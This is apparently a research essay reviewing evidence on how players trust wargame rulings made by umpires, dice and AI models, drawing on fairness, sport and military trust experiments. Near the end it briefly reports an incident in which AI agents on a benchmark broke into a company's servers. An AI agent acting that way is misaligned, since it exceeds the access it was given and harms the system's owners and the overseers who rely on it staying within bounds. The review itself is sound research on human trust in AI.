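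Booth expects the complaints to change, but doesn't predict whether there would be more or fewer of them, and offers no data. For example, instead of objecting that the umpire used to serve in submarines, Blue players might object that the software has made up a submarine. Compton and colleagues could be right that people question machines less often, but if Booth is also right, players would still complain.

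The U.S. Army War College has tried using a language model to help adjudicate a student wargame. The War Room article *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) describes the college's Pacific Strategy exercise, in which teams spend three days on a crisis and war over Taiwan. They brief the faculty on their plans and submit them in writing. The model compares the two sides' plans and recommends an outcome. When the plans lead to large-scale combat, the faculty decide what happens and the model estimates the losses. In one turn, it estimated that China had lost about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades in a failed southern landing. Instructors corrected the model's occasional hallucinations and changed some results to suit the lesson.

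Spahr and colleagues, who helped to build the exercise, call the results "universally positive" and report that the faculty judged the game a success. They report no measure of what students thought of the rulings. They also want agreed figures for questions such as how far a carrier can sail in 72 hours, partly to stop "highly competitive students from calling foul", so they evidently expect students to keep arguing even when a language model is involved.

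Even if every student had accepted every ruling, it would be hard to attribute that to the model. A faculty member briefed the main results in person, and a detailed written report followed 30 to 60 minutes later. Students may have trusted the instructors, or seen little point in contradicting them. The instructors' changes could also have reduced students' trust in the model. Yanoschik, who worked on Army simulation experiments at Fort Benning, warns that participants lose confidence in a computer model when staff override its results without an established procedure.

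NATO's Joint Warfare Centre came closer to a useful test, apparently without intending to. *From Strategy to Code* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) describes its November 2025 experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, which had three phases. In the first, AI played a complete game alone and produced a coherent story, but with "critical procedural failures". In the second, people played with the AI's help and found it good at teaching the rules but weaker at applying them accurately. In the third, the designers gave the AI the rules in a more structured format, and it followed them better and adjudicated more clearly.

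A well-told story that breaks the rules is a good test of automation bias, and here the AI made such errors without anyone planting them. The centre could have counted how many of these errors the players in the second phase noticed by themselves, but its account covers the AI's performance and not how the players responded to individual rulings.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given wargame players the same rulings while randomly varying whether an umpire, dice or a computer supposedly made them. Epstein also reports finding no study that compares adjudication methods while holding everything else fixed. Such a study may exist but not be public, since Burns and colleagues expect much of the data from deterrence wargames to stay classified for a long time.

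The common claim is therefore untested. People who run wargames for a living may well have noticed a real pattern, but it could have other causes. Designers tend to give models the questions with the best data, such as whether a radar detects a missile, and leave umpires to decide how an ally's government reacts. Players would probably argue more about the ally's reaction even if a computer ruled on both.

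Memory could exaggerate the pattern as well. Suppose that players in a game the size of Global 14B disputed 20 of the 214 items of feedback after a move. The adjudicators would remember the arguments, even though the players had accepted 91 per cent of the human rulings. Researchers would need a similar count for a computer's rulings to show that players accept those more often.

If Compton and colleagues are right, players in a test with randomly assigned labels should let more planted errors pass when the label reads "computer". Testing Booth's prediction requires recording what players object to as well as how often, because two groups could make the same number of challenges for different reasons. Researchers should also run the test on adjudication teams, because in the games Compton and colleagues describe, the umpires would see the model's answer before the players did.

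## Human, algorithmic and random decisions compared in civilian life

Civilian researchers have come closer to the comparison that wargaming lacks. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) asked 358 American adults what should happen when two equally good AI models disagree about a case. The cases ranged from detecting a tumour to upgrading an airline passenger. Each participant read about one kind of case and chose eight times between two ways of settling the disagreement. People chose to let a human expert decide 79.5 per cent of the time when that was one of the two options, but picked a random outcome only 27.9 per cent of the time.

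Participants even preferred keeping the first model's answer to choosing at random. Meyer and colleagues point out that the two methods differ little for someone whom the system judges only once, because the developers could just as well have used the other model. Wargame designers often have to choose between combat models in the same way. If Blue's destroyer would sink under one model and survive under an equally good one, its fate depends on an arbitrary choice of model, but players will probably find the result less arbitrary than a coin toss.

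The survey is a limited guide to dice because its random option was a fallback for cases that AI had failed to settle, and no one had considered what its odds should be.

### Equal chances, but not by coin

Most of the evidence on how people react to decisions made by chance comes from ten experiments in *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010), mainly with Dutch students. In the first, 119 students read about two crash victims who both needed the only free intensive-care bed. One was a 69-year-old woman who had the right of way, and the other was a 32-year-old man who had caused the accident. Among students asked to judge the arguments, 59 per cent thought the case for each patient equally strong, but only 17 per cent of those asked to choose what to do would toss a coin.

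The paper's subtitle calls such decisions "inappropriate but fair", but participants apparently considered a coin fair only compared with other random methods, not as a way to decide who gets the bed. When the researchers asked another group which decision would be the fairest, 36 per cent chose the coin. In a later experiment, students who had seen only one version of the story rated the coin's fairness at about 3 out of 10. When the coin was compared with other random methods, 39 per cent ranked it as the fairest of four, ahead of drawing a name, picking a room number or leaving the choice to a nurse.

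The wording made a large difference. Only 30 per cent of one group would toss a coin for the bed, but 67 per cent of a second group would use "a random device" and 78 per cent of a third would give both patients an equal chance. A coin toss does both, so the students were objecting to the coin rather than to random choice or equal chances. This is the best experimental support for Mouat's impression that some players resist dice for reasons unrelated to the odds. It suggests that a designer could avoid some objections by having a computer draw the number, although nobody seems to have tried this with wargame players.

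People also minded the coin less when less depended on it. About half the students would let it choose between a play and a concert. More depended on the coin toss that decided the 1968 European championship semi-final between Italy and the Soviet Union. Italy won, and people disliked the method so much that penalty kicks replaced it. Luck affects penalties too, but the players can influence the result.

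Students also found a coin toss more acceptable when they had reason to suspect the human decision-maker of bias. They rated the acceptability of tossing a coin for a donated kidney at 3.7 out of 10, and at 5.5 when the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients. Wargame players who think the umpire favours Red might accept dice more readily for the same reason.

In a wargame, however, a die that settles a missile attack is usually rolled after the odds have been set by reasoning, whereas the doctors' coin replaces reasoning. Chance would also affect the real attack, but nothing about the two patients is random. Players may therefore dislike dice less than Keren and Teigen's students disliked the coin.

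### Mechanical tasks and human tasks

*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Overall, people thought algorithmic decisions about hiring and managing staff were less fair than human ones and trusted them less.

An influential early experiment suggested that this depends on the task. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, gave each of 228 Americans a short story about a worker and a decision made by either a manager or an algorithm. Two of the four stories involved tasks Lee classed as mechanical, and two involved tasks that seemed to need human skills such as intuition. Participants rated how fair the decision was, from 1 to 7.

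| Task | Type | Manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory maintenance | Mechanical | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Scheduling café shifts | Mechanical | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Selecting job applicants | Human | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | Human | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The differences for the mechanical tasks were not statistically significant, but each average came from only about 28 people, so Lee could easily have missed a small gap in perceived fairness. The café scores were low for both human and algorithmic decisions because participants objected to calling someone in at a few hours' notice.

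Lee had expected the algorithm to seem fairer at the human tasks, where a manager has more room for favouritism. Some participants called it unbiased, but more doubted that it could judge tone of voice or spot a good candidate with the wrong keywords. Participants often justified the manager's decisions by assuming that someone in that position must be qualified to make them.

"Mechanical" may just mean a task that people expect a computer to do well. In Lee's pilot test, 21 people thought algorithms slightly better than managers at the first two tasks and worse at the other two. If fairness ratings follow such expectations, they will change as the technology does, and Lee ran the experiment in September 2016, long before most people had used a language model. Moritz and colleagues also examined the type of task, but they single out the type of interaction and the extent of the decision as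 the conditions that make a difference, so it is unclear how far Lee's pattern holds.

If this does hold for wargames, players should find a computer about as fair as an umpire in deciding whether a radar detects a missile, but less fair in deciding whether an ally's government closes its ports. Many games would give the second decision to a person who can consult a model's estimate. That arrangement did well in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), where people judged the fairness of decisions in stories about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. They gave the highest scores to machine predictions combined with a large human role and the lowest to machines deciding alone. People deciding alone scored in between, level with machine predictions combined with a small human role, so an umpire who merely signs off on the computer's result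 might seem little fairer than one who decides alone.

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that the human decision-maker's profile also affected perceived fairness, by changing how able and honest that person seemed.

People may also judge algorithms differently before and after a decision. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an online experiment by researchers at the University of Portsmouth and a Max Planck institute. Participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, but were then less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions and thought them less fair. Players might therefore prefer the computer if surveyed before a game and the human umpire if surveyed afterwards.

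### When an algorithm discriminates

People may think an algorithm less fair than a human and still be less angry when it discriminates against a group. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a company whose screening consistently rated women lower than men. Half read that a personnel specialist gave the ratings, and half that an algorithm did. In the main test, with 770 people, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. A smaller study found that people also considered the algorithm more objective than a specialist who had done the same thing, at 51 against 25.

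The difference in outrage wasn't statistically significant in the first 240 participants, and the researchers then recruited more. That would be a reason to doubt the finding if it stood alone, but it held in five further studies. The difference was smallest in the most representative of these, a sample of 1,503 people in the UK, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Outrage at the algorithm was still considerable.

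Bigman and colleagues explain their finding by arguing that people don't think an algorithm can be prejudiced. Participants became more outraged when they learned that the programmers were men at a company with a reputation for sexism. Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli also found in 2021 that people suspect less bias in algorithms, but they stress the belief that algorithms apply the same rules to everyone and ignore who the person is. Lee's participants complained about much the same trait, so ignoring individual differences can make an algorithm seem both less biased and less fair.

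Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) found the reverse in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects. The conflict concerns perceived motives, and it suggests that assuming people will always give a machine the benefit of the doubt is risky.

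The wargame equivalent is a ruling method that consistently favours one side. Blue may suspect favouritism and say so if an umpire keeps undervaluing its decoys, but may treat the same error in a combat model as a technical limitation and never ask who chose the figures. The experiment with the sexist programmers suggests that players might examine a model more closely if they were told that its data came from the office that wants to buy Red's kind of missile.

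### Having a say

Job applicants may care about being able to dispute a hiring decision, even though they can't choose it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The researchers varied the systems' features at random to estimate how much each feature changed a system's chance of being chosen.

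Involving a human in the decision raised that chance by about 27 percentage points. Cutting the system's wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent of qualified applicants raised it by a similar amount, 28.5 points. A right to have a human review a rejection added 15.6 points, an explanation 12.8 and an independent audit for bias 6.8.

The value people placed on an appeal differed by less than 3 points between a system that wrongly rejected 10 per cent of good applicants and one that wrongly rejected 30 per cent. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think people may value the right to appeal partly for itself, because it shows respect. They also mention less flattering possibilities, for instance that applicants doubt an appeal will work in a system that makes so many errors. The choices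 were hypothetical and the appeals had no drawbacks, unlike an objection that holds up a wargame.

The idea that procedure matters in itself is much older than AI hiring. Wang and colleagues cite Robert Folger's 1977 finding that having a say, which psychologists call "voice", reduced people's sense of injustice even when it didn't improve their outcome. Allan Lind and colleagues later found that voice made decisions seem fairer even when it came too late to change them. According to a 1996 review by Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld, fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad result.

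In a wargame, this means the side that loses the destroyer most needs a hearing. Blue may see the loss as fairer after arguing about the decoys, even if the ruling stands, so a designer could use a hearing to make players content with a poor model.

### Line calls and strike zones

Sport is closer to wargaming than hiring is, because the machine rules during play on people who are trying to win. Hawk-Eye, the best-known system in tennis, uses several cameras to estimate the ball's path and then shows an animation of where it landed. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2008 that the animation hides the system's margin of error. In one of their examples, from the 2007 Wimbledon final, Hawk-Eye ruled a shot by Rafael Nadal in by about a millimetre. The makers put its average error at 3.6 millimetres, so the call could easily have been wrong, but viewers saw a sharp mark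 touching the line.

A wargame display can mislead in the same way, because the icon of a sinking destroyer looks the same whether the model's estimated chance of a sinking was 95 per cent or 51 per cent.

Major League Baseball brought in a more limited system for the 2026 season. A human umpire still calls every pitch a ball or a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately appeal to a computer that tracks the ball. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. In the league's 2025 spring-training trial, players made about four challenges a game and won 52 per cent of them. Players challenge only the calls they doubt and think worth the risk, so this percentage isn't the umpires' overall error rate. Players also can't appeal against the computer, so the figures don't show that they believe it.

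Baseball's order of authority is the reverse of semi-rigid adjudication, since the computer has the last word over the umpire.

### From applicants and athletes to wargame players

The stakes in a wargame are harder to judge than those in a hospital or a job application. Simulated losses don't kill anyone, so players may tolerate dice and computers better than patients or applicants would. Meyer and colleagues found that people preferred human experts more strongly when more was at stake. But a game can influence what a navy buys, and an officer may be embarrassed in front of colleagues. The same player could accept a die in a training game and object to it in a game about next year's budget.

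Wargame players also tend to know more about the subject than the participants in the civilian experiments, most of whom were students or members of the public judging brief stories. A naval officer may know a destroyer's defences better than the person who programmed the model, and so have good reason to reject a ruling that a student would accept. For multinational games, it also matters that data on the perceived fairness of algorithms came almost entirely from Western democracies, according to a 2022 review summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025).

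Lee's finding about rank probably applies in part to wargames. Participants thought a manager's decision was fair because of the manager's position, and junior officers may think the same of a senior umpire's ruling. But the participants could criticise the manager anonymously and without consequences, whereas a captain who disputes an admiral's ruling takes a risk.

Most of the experiments also involved a single decision, whereas a wargame may involve hundreds. Wang and colleagues cite research by Berkeley Dietvorst and others showing that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, so players who trust a combat model on the first turn may not trust it on the fifth if they have noticed an error. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a short naval battle game with two AI advisers, one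 for attack and one for defence. Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but often blamed the wrong adviser. The sample was small and players could ignore the advisers, but the same confusion is likely in a wargame. If a faulty ruling about radar on turn two leads to the loss of a destroyer on turn five, Blue will probably dispute the turn-five result instead of the radar ruling.

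The hardest difference to get around is that a wargame ruling can't be checked against a true answer. In tennis, the ball landed in a definite place, and Wang and colleagues could tell applicants how often each imaginary system was wrong. That error rate affected applicants' choices as much as the presence of a human did. Wargame players have no such figure, so they must judge the adjudicator by other things, such as who it is, how the result looks and whether anyone listened to them.

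## Over-trust and distrust of algorithms among military personnel

Armed forces have killed people by mistake both by trusting machines too much and by trusting them too little. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame the accidents partly on faults in the automated identification system and partly on an organisational habit of leaving it on its automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

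Accidents don't show whether over-trust or distrust is more common, so researchers have given soldiers, officer cadets and members of the public information from a machine and recorded what they did with it. None of these experiments was a wargame, but some participants were the kind of people who play them.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played five easier rounds and five harder ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, with part or all of an identifying feature hidden.

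After each answer, an adviser gave its own view in eight rounds out of nine, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether to call the adviser an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether to say that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. They also randomized whether the advice was right, so the adviser was wrong about half the time however they described it.

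Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Most were poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. After AI advice, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Participants also changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, and less than 2 points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested. They followed the human's advice more often than the AI's when both were described as well tested, but the AI's more often when both were described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect a half-trained human to make more mistakes than a half-trained algorithm.

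They mainly wanted to know how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, people who knew a little to be overconfident in it, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as was warranted. They gave each participant a background score between 0 and 1, based on two quiz questions, familiarity with AI, and experience of programming and of products that use AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the lowest score, rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

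The curve is uncertain at high background scores. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and nobody's background score was above 0.9. The published coefficients give 16 per cent only at a score of 1, and about 19 per cent at 0.9. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall to roughly the starting level, but not much of a drop below it.

The curve also counts every change of answer, including corrections, so its peak shows where people relied on AI most, not where they relied on it too much. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that fixed a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This is a better sign of calibration, since knowing more about AI seems to have helped these people choose which advice to follow.

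### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, because nothing about the task should make the two groups answer differently. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

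| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Share agreeing that AI is more accurate than humans, minus share disagreeing | +26.6 points | −6.9 points |
| Easier rounds counted as automation bias | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Easier rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. The estimates in the last row cover only easier rounds with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, don't overlap. The cadets' greater skill at spotting aircraft therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

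The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it had been well tested and 4.6 per cent when told it hadn't, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI mattered little to either group. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets did respond sensibly to the information they had, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one. A wargame player who relies on a combat model because the opening briefing called it "validated" would be behaving like these cadets, and that reliance would be justified only if the briefing was accurate.

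According to the table, the cadets rejected correct advice as often as the public did, but this comparison may not mean much. The paper's stated measure includes only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. If 702 members of the public each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, they received it in about 1,560 rounds, and random advice should have contradicted them in only half of those. The paper reports 1,592 rounds. The same calculation gives 524 rounds with AI advice for the cadets, and the paper reports 516. The counts therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who answered correctly and kept the answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as averse to algorithms. If so, the study shows that cadets were harder to mislead but doesn't show how often either group rejected useful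 advice.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but say they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public, and ChatGPT came out in between. The cadets also all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Cadets are not yet officers, and Kahn and colleagues want the test repeated with sergeants and mid-career officers, who are more likely to take part in a serious wargame.

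### Approving a strike

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system that armed forces use to choose targets, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's outline of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey in which participants assess intelligence about targets from either AI or human analysts. It leaves open whether participants would defer to the AI as more objective or prefer human analysts because of worries about AI's limits and accountability.

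*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The study found no automation bias, and its abstract, quoted in full in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the results "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Neither account gives the size of the gap.

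Participants' lower approval of the machine's strikes was unjustified, and so aversion in the strict sense, only if they had reason to think the machine as reliable as an intelligence officer. Comparing the two sources also can't rule out that participants trusted both too much. If half the proposed strikes rested on bad intelligence, and participants approved 80 per cent of the officers' proposals and 70 per cent of the machine's, they would look averse to the machine while still approving many of its mistakes.

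According to the abstract, adding "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and made participants evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky goes further, saying that more detailed information eliminated the gap. The gap could have closed because participants approved more of the machine's strikes or fewer of the officers', and these would have very different consequences. A smaller gap would be an improvement only if the details helped people tell sound recommendations from unsound ones.

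A monograph from the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence staff, reports that people's willingness to use a machine can differ from their success in using it. Experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI agent's recommendations were easier to explain, but people who rated themselves as experts engaged reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. People who rated themselves as non-experts accepted more recommendations when the agent presented them differently each time, so a change in presentation can raise acceptance without improving the advice.

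### Where the results agree and conflict

How much an algorithm influences people seems to depend heavily on whether they can see the answer for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers 12 short films each. The trainees played a gunner protecting colleagues and decided whether to shoot a stranger, who might be carrying a rifle or only a camera or phone. Some films had labels imitating object-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees made the lawful choice. They could usually see what the stranger was holding, and the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. The estimates were imprecise, though, so the experiment might have missed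 a moderate effect.

By contrast, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports that random feedback from an AI made people about 20 per cent less accurate at identifying threats in two simulations. They were less confident, and more likely to defer to the AI, when their first identification had been wrong. That fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people who did badly during practice changed their answers more often. These results suggest that people rely on a machine when they doubt their own judgement, even if its advice is random.

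Stakes may explain another part of the conflict. In *Overtrust*, people were less willing to reverse an initial identification of a civilian ally than one of an enemy. So they resisted advice that would lead to harm more than advice that would prevent it. The Israeli participants were likewise most reluctant to follow the machine when a strike threatened civilians. The gap in approvals between the two sources widened in these cases, whereas general caution would have lowered approvals equally for both. This suggests that the participants were particularly unwilling to kill civilians on a machine's recommendation.

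Military experience alone doesn't explain how much people trust algorithms, since the West Point cadets treated human and AI advisers almost alike, while the Israeli personnel clearly preferred humans. The difference could come from the tasks, because misidentifying an aircraft in a quiz harmed nobody, even in the story. It could also come from what participants already knew. Israeli forces have used AI targeting systems in Gaza, amid heavy criticism, and some participants may have had firm opinions about such systems before the experiment.

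### From advice to rulings

Suppose a combat model rules that a missile has put Blue's destroyer out of action for a month. The experiments measured how people respond to advice, so they can help predict how Blue's officers will respond to this ruling only if several differences between advice and rulings don't affect their response.

The aircraft in the pictures was in fact either friendly or hostile, but the damage to the destroyer exists only in the game. Blue's officers can check the ruling against the rules and their own experience, but not against a real ship. If people rely on machines more when they can't check them, players should be more inclined to believe rulings than the cadets were to believe advice. Officers who have served on destroyers may react more like the Australian trainees and trust their own judgement. The same players could then accept the model's ruling on a new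 missile that none of them has used, but dispute its estimate of how fast their own crew would repair a radar.

Lower stakes should also make players more accepting, since aversion was strongest where the most civilians would be hurt. The difference in stakes is smaller than it first appears, though, because the civilians in *Black Box Warfare* were imaginary too. Responsibility differs more. The Israeli participants had to approve a strike and could feel answerable for it, whereas players learn from a ruling what has already happened in the game and don't have to authorise it. If part of the aversion came from reluctance to let a machine decide who dies, that part should disappear when the machine only calculates whether a missile hit.

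The effect of time pressure is harder to predict. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds combined tighter time limits with better-hidden aircraft and always came last, so it is unclear how much of the extra reliance came from time pressure. Most wargames allow more than 10 seconds per ruling, but players spend that time planning their next move, and there may be hundreds of rulings. Shereshevsky raises a similar concern about targeting, where a machine might propose 50 targets a day while human analysts find 100 in a year. Players with hundreds of rulings to read will probably check fewer of them. A game played by email, with days between moves, would give them more time to check.

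Senior officers watching a wargame could make players privately more doubtful of an algorithm's rulings but less willing to challenge them openly. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a study of hiring software, assumes that people think harder about a machine's recommendation when someone reminds them that it can be wrong and that they are responsible for the decision. A captain who expects an admiral to ask about a ruling may therefore read it more carefully. The same captain may be less willing to call it wrong in front of the admiral, particularly if the admiral's staff chose the model.

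Superiors can also dictate how much personnel rely on an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake is the organisation's, even if no individual is biased. They discuss Lavender, the Israeli system that suggested suspected combatants as targets. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to approve each suggestion. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. A game director who announces that the model's results will stand makes a similar decision, so the players' compliance shows little about what they think of the model.

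Wargame players' lack of any right to refuse a ruling matters most, because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. A participant in the aircraft experiment who hesitated, got bored or ran out of time would usually keep the first answer, and so reject any advice that contradicted it. An Israeli officer who was unsure could decline to approve the strike. But a wargame player who does nothing accepts the ruling. The same uncertain person could therefore seem averse to algorithms in the laboratory and biased in their favour in a wargame, without any change in their beliefs. So the cadets' low error rate and the Israelis' aversion don't show that wargame players will catch a machine's mistakes.

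On the other hand, people who can't ignore a bad ruling have more reason to complain about it. A cadet who thought the adviser was wrong could keep the first answer without objecting, but a Blue commander who disagrees with a ruling may have lost a destroyer because of it. Players may therefore object more often than advice experiments would suggest, especially when the ruling hurts their side. They would then challenge more sound rulings as well as more mistaken ones.

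Horowitz and Kahn's participants also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas wargame players normally see the ruling before they have worked out what they think should have happened. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which 150 Spanish adults used a faulty AI to help judge whether defendants were guilty. The researchers expected people to follow the AI less if they had to give their own verdict first. If that expectation is right, the aircraft experiments understate how far a ruling can shape players' beliefs.

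The results apply much more directly to umpires in semi-rigid games. These umpires receive a combat model's proposed result as advice they can refuse, and they are often experienced officers. The cadet study suggests that they might resist some of the model's mistakes, at least when the rulebook or the map makes those mistakes visible. *Black Box Warfare* suggests that they might trust a colleague's estimate over the model's. But if an umpire is in a hurry and does nothing, the model's result will usually stand, whereas an Israeli participant who did nothing stopped the strike.

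## How consistent and accurate machine adjudicators are

A hurried umpire may let a combat model's result stand without checking it. The risk depends on how often the model is wrong, but the armed forces that have recently tried machine adjudicators have published little about the machines' error rates. The most useful measurements come from an exercise with scripted players and from role-playing games, in which a game master does much the same job as an umpire.

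### What machines decide in current games

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre gave AI the most freedom. When AI played alone in the Frontlines of Rasputitsa experiment, it both made the moves and ruled on them. In the later phases, it helped people make rulings and interpret players' intentions. The AI improved after the designers restructured the rules, which suggests that some of its earlier errors came from how they had first presented the rules. The centre gives no figures for the improvement, so it is unclear how often the AI still broke the rules.

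At the U.S. Army War College, instructors made the final decisions, but the language model influenced more than the casualty figures. It helped write the intelligence summaries listing the enemy units students had found, and it built a timeline of the six-month crisis from the two sides' plans. The instructors gave it no criteria for recommending an outcome. According to the War Room article on the exercise, the model assessed how the plans balanced risk against decisiveness, how well they combined forces on land, at sea and elsewhere, and how they involved allies. These criteria largely match the college's curriculum and are a sensible basis for grading a student's plan, but a plan could score well on all three and still lose the battle.

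The college's seminars didn't all use the same model. The government-provided system kept freezing and losing information, so they moved to commercial ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often on instructors' own subscriptions. Two seminars could have submitted identical plans and received different recommendations. The article doesn't mention anyone running the same plans through more than one model.

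The U.S. Naval War College gave software a narrower role in Global 21, a game with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, November 2026). A set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped determine whether forces could detect, locate and track some of the ships at sea. A few players, known as the Battle Watch, made the tactical decisions that the simulation needed, such as a ship's course and speed, but had to stay within the orders that the commanders had already submitted. Language models helped analyse the game but made no rulings.

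Even this limited role can matter a great deal, because Red can't fire at a destroyer it hasn't found. Compton and colleagues believe that Virtual Wizard made detection more realistic, but they don't compare its results with umpires' rulings or with real detections. They did compare the findings of the AI that analysed the game with those of human analysts, keeping the two sets separate, and concluded that the AI was better at describing events than at judging which ones mattered.

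Two of the three also wrote the 2025 article that accused people of taking a model's results as given. They now warn that a college that buys models without hiring experts to question them will end up doing the same. The experts need to understand both the software and naval operations, because someone who can run a simulation may not notice that its output makes no operational sense.

Some of the engineers who supply such models are more confident. Philip Costello, whose Navy department provided modelling for an earlier Naval War College game, described the output as "hard data" on what will most likely happen. He told the Naval Sea Systems Command that modelling gives people more confidence in a result than a debate among experts does. That claim is about how people feel about the results, and it would be just as true if the model had the wrong figures for a missile's range.

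Muurmans, Bezemer and Toubman (2025), in *A Computer-Assisted Multi-Domain Operations Wargaming Concept*, propose combining a language model with simulations. In their prototype, built at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, the model reads the player's orders and passes them to specialised simulators, which calculate the effects. This should stop the model from inventing a missile's range. But it could still misread an order or choose the wrong simulator, and it also writes the enemy's plan, so good simulators don't guarantee a good ruling. Muurmans and colleagues call early experiments positive but recommend "a healthy level of distrust" towards the model's output, and they have not yet validated the system.

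### Ruling on the same action twice

Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy, because an experimenter only has to ask for the same ruling again. Epstein did this in 2026 with an exercise based on a real incident from that July. AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the exercise, seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, take actions over six one-month turns. The experiment used nine games of 42 actions each, 378 in all, and kept the original die roll for every action.

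The players' fixed script makes the game less realistic but the rulings much easier to compare. If players could react, a different ruling on the first turn would lead to different actions on the second, and nobody could tell which later changes came from the adjudicator.

Epstein compared four methods. Under the rigid method, a formula turns the player's claimed chance of success into a target for a twenty-sided die:

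target = (100 − claimed percentage) / 5 + 1

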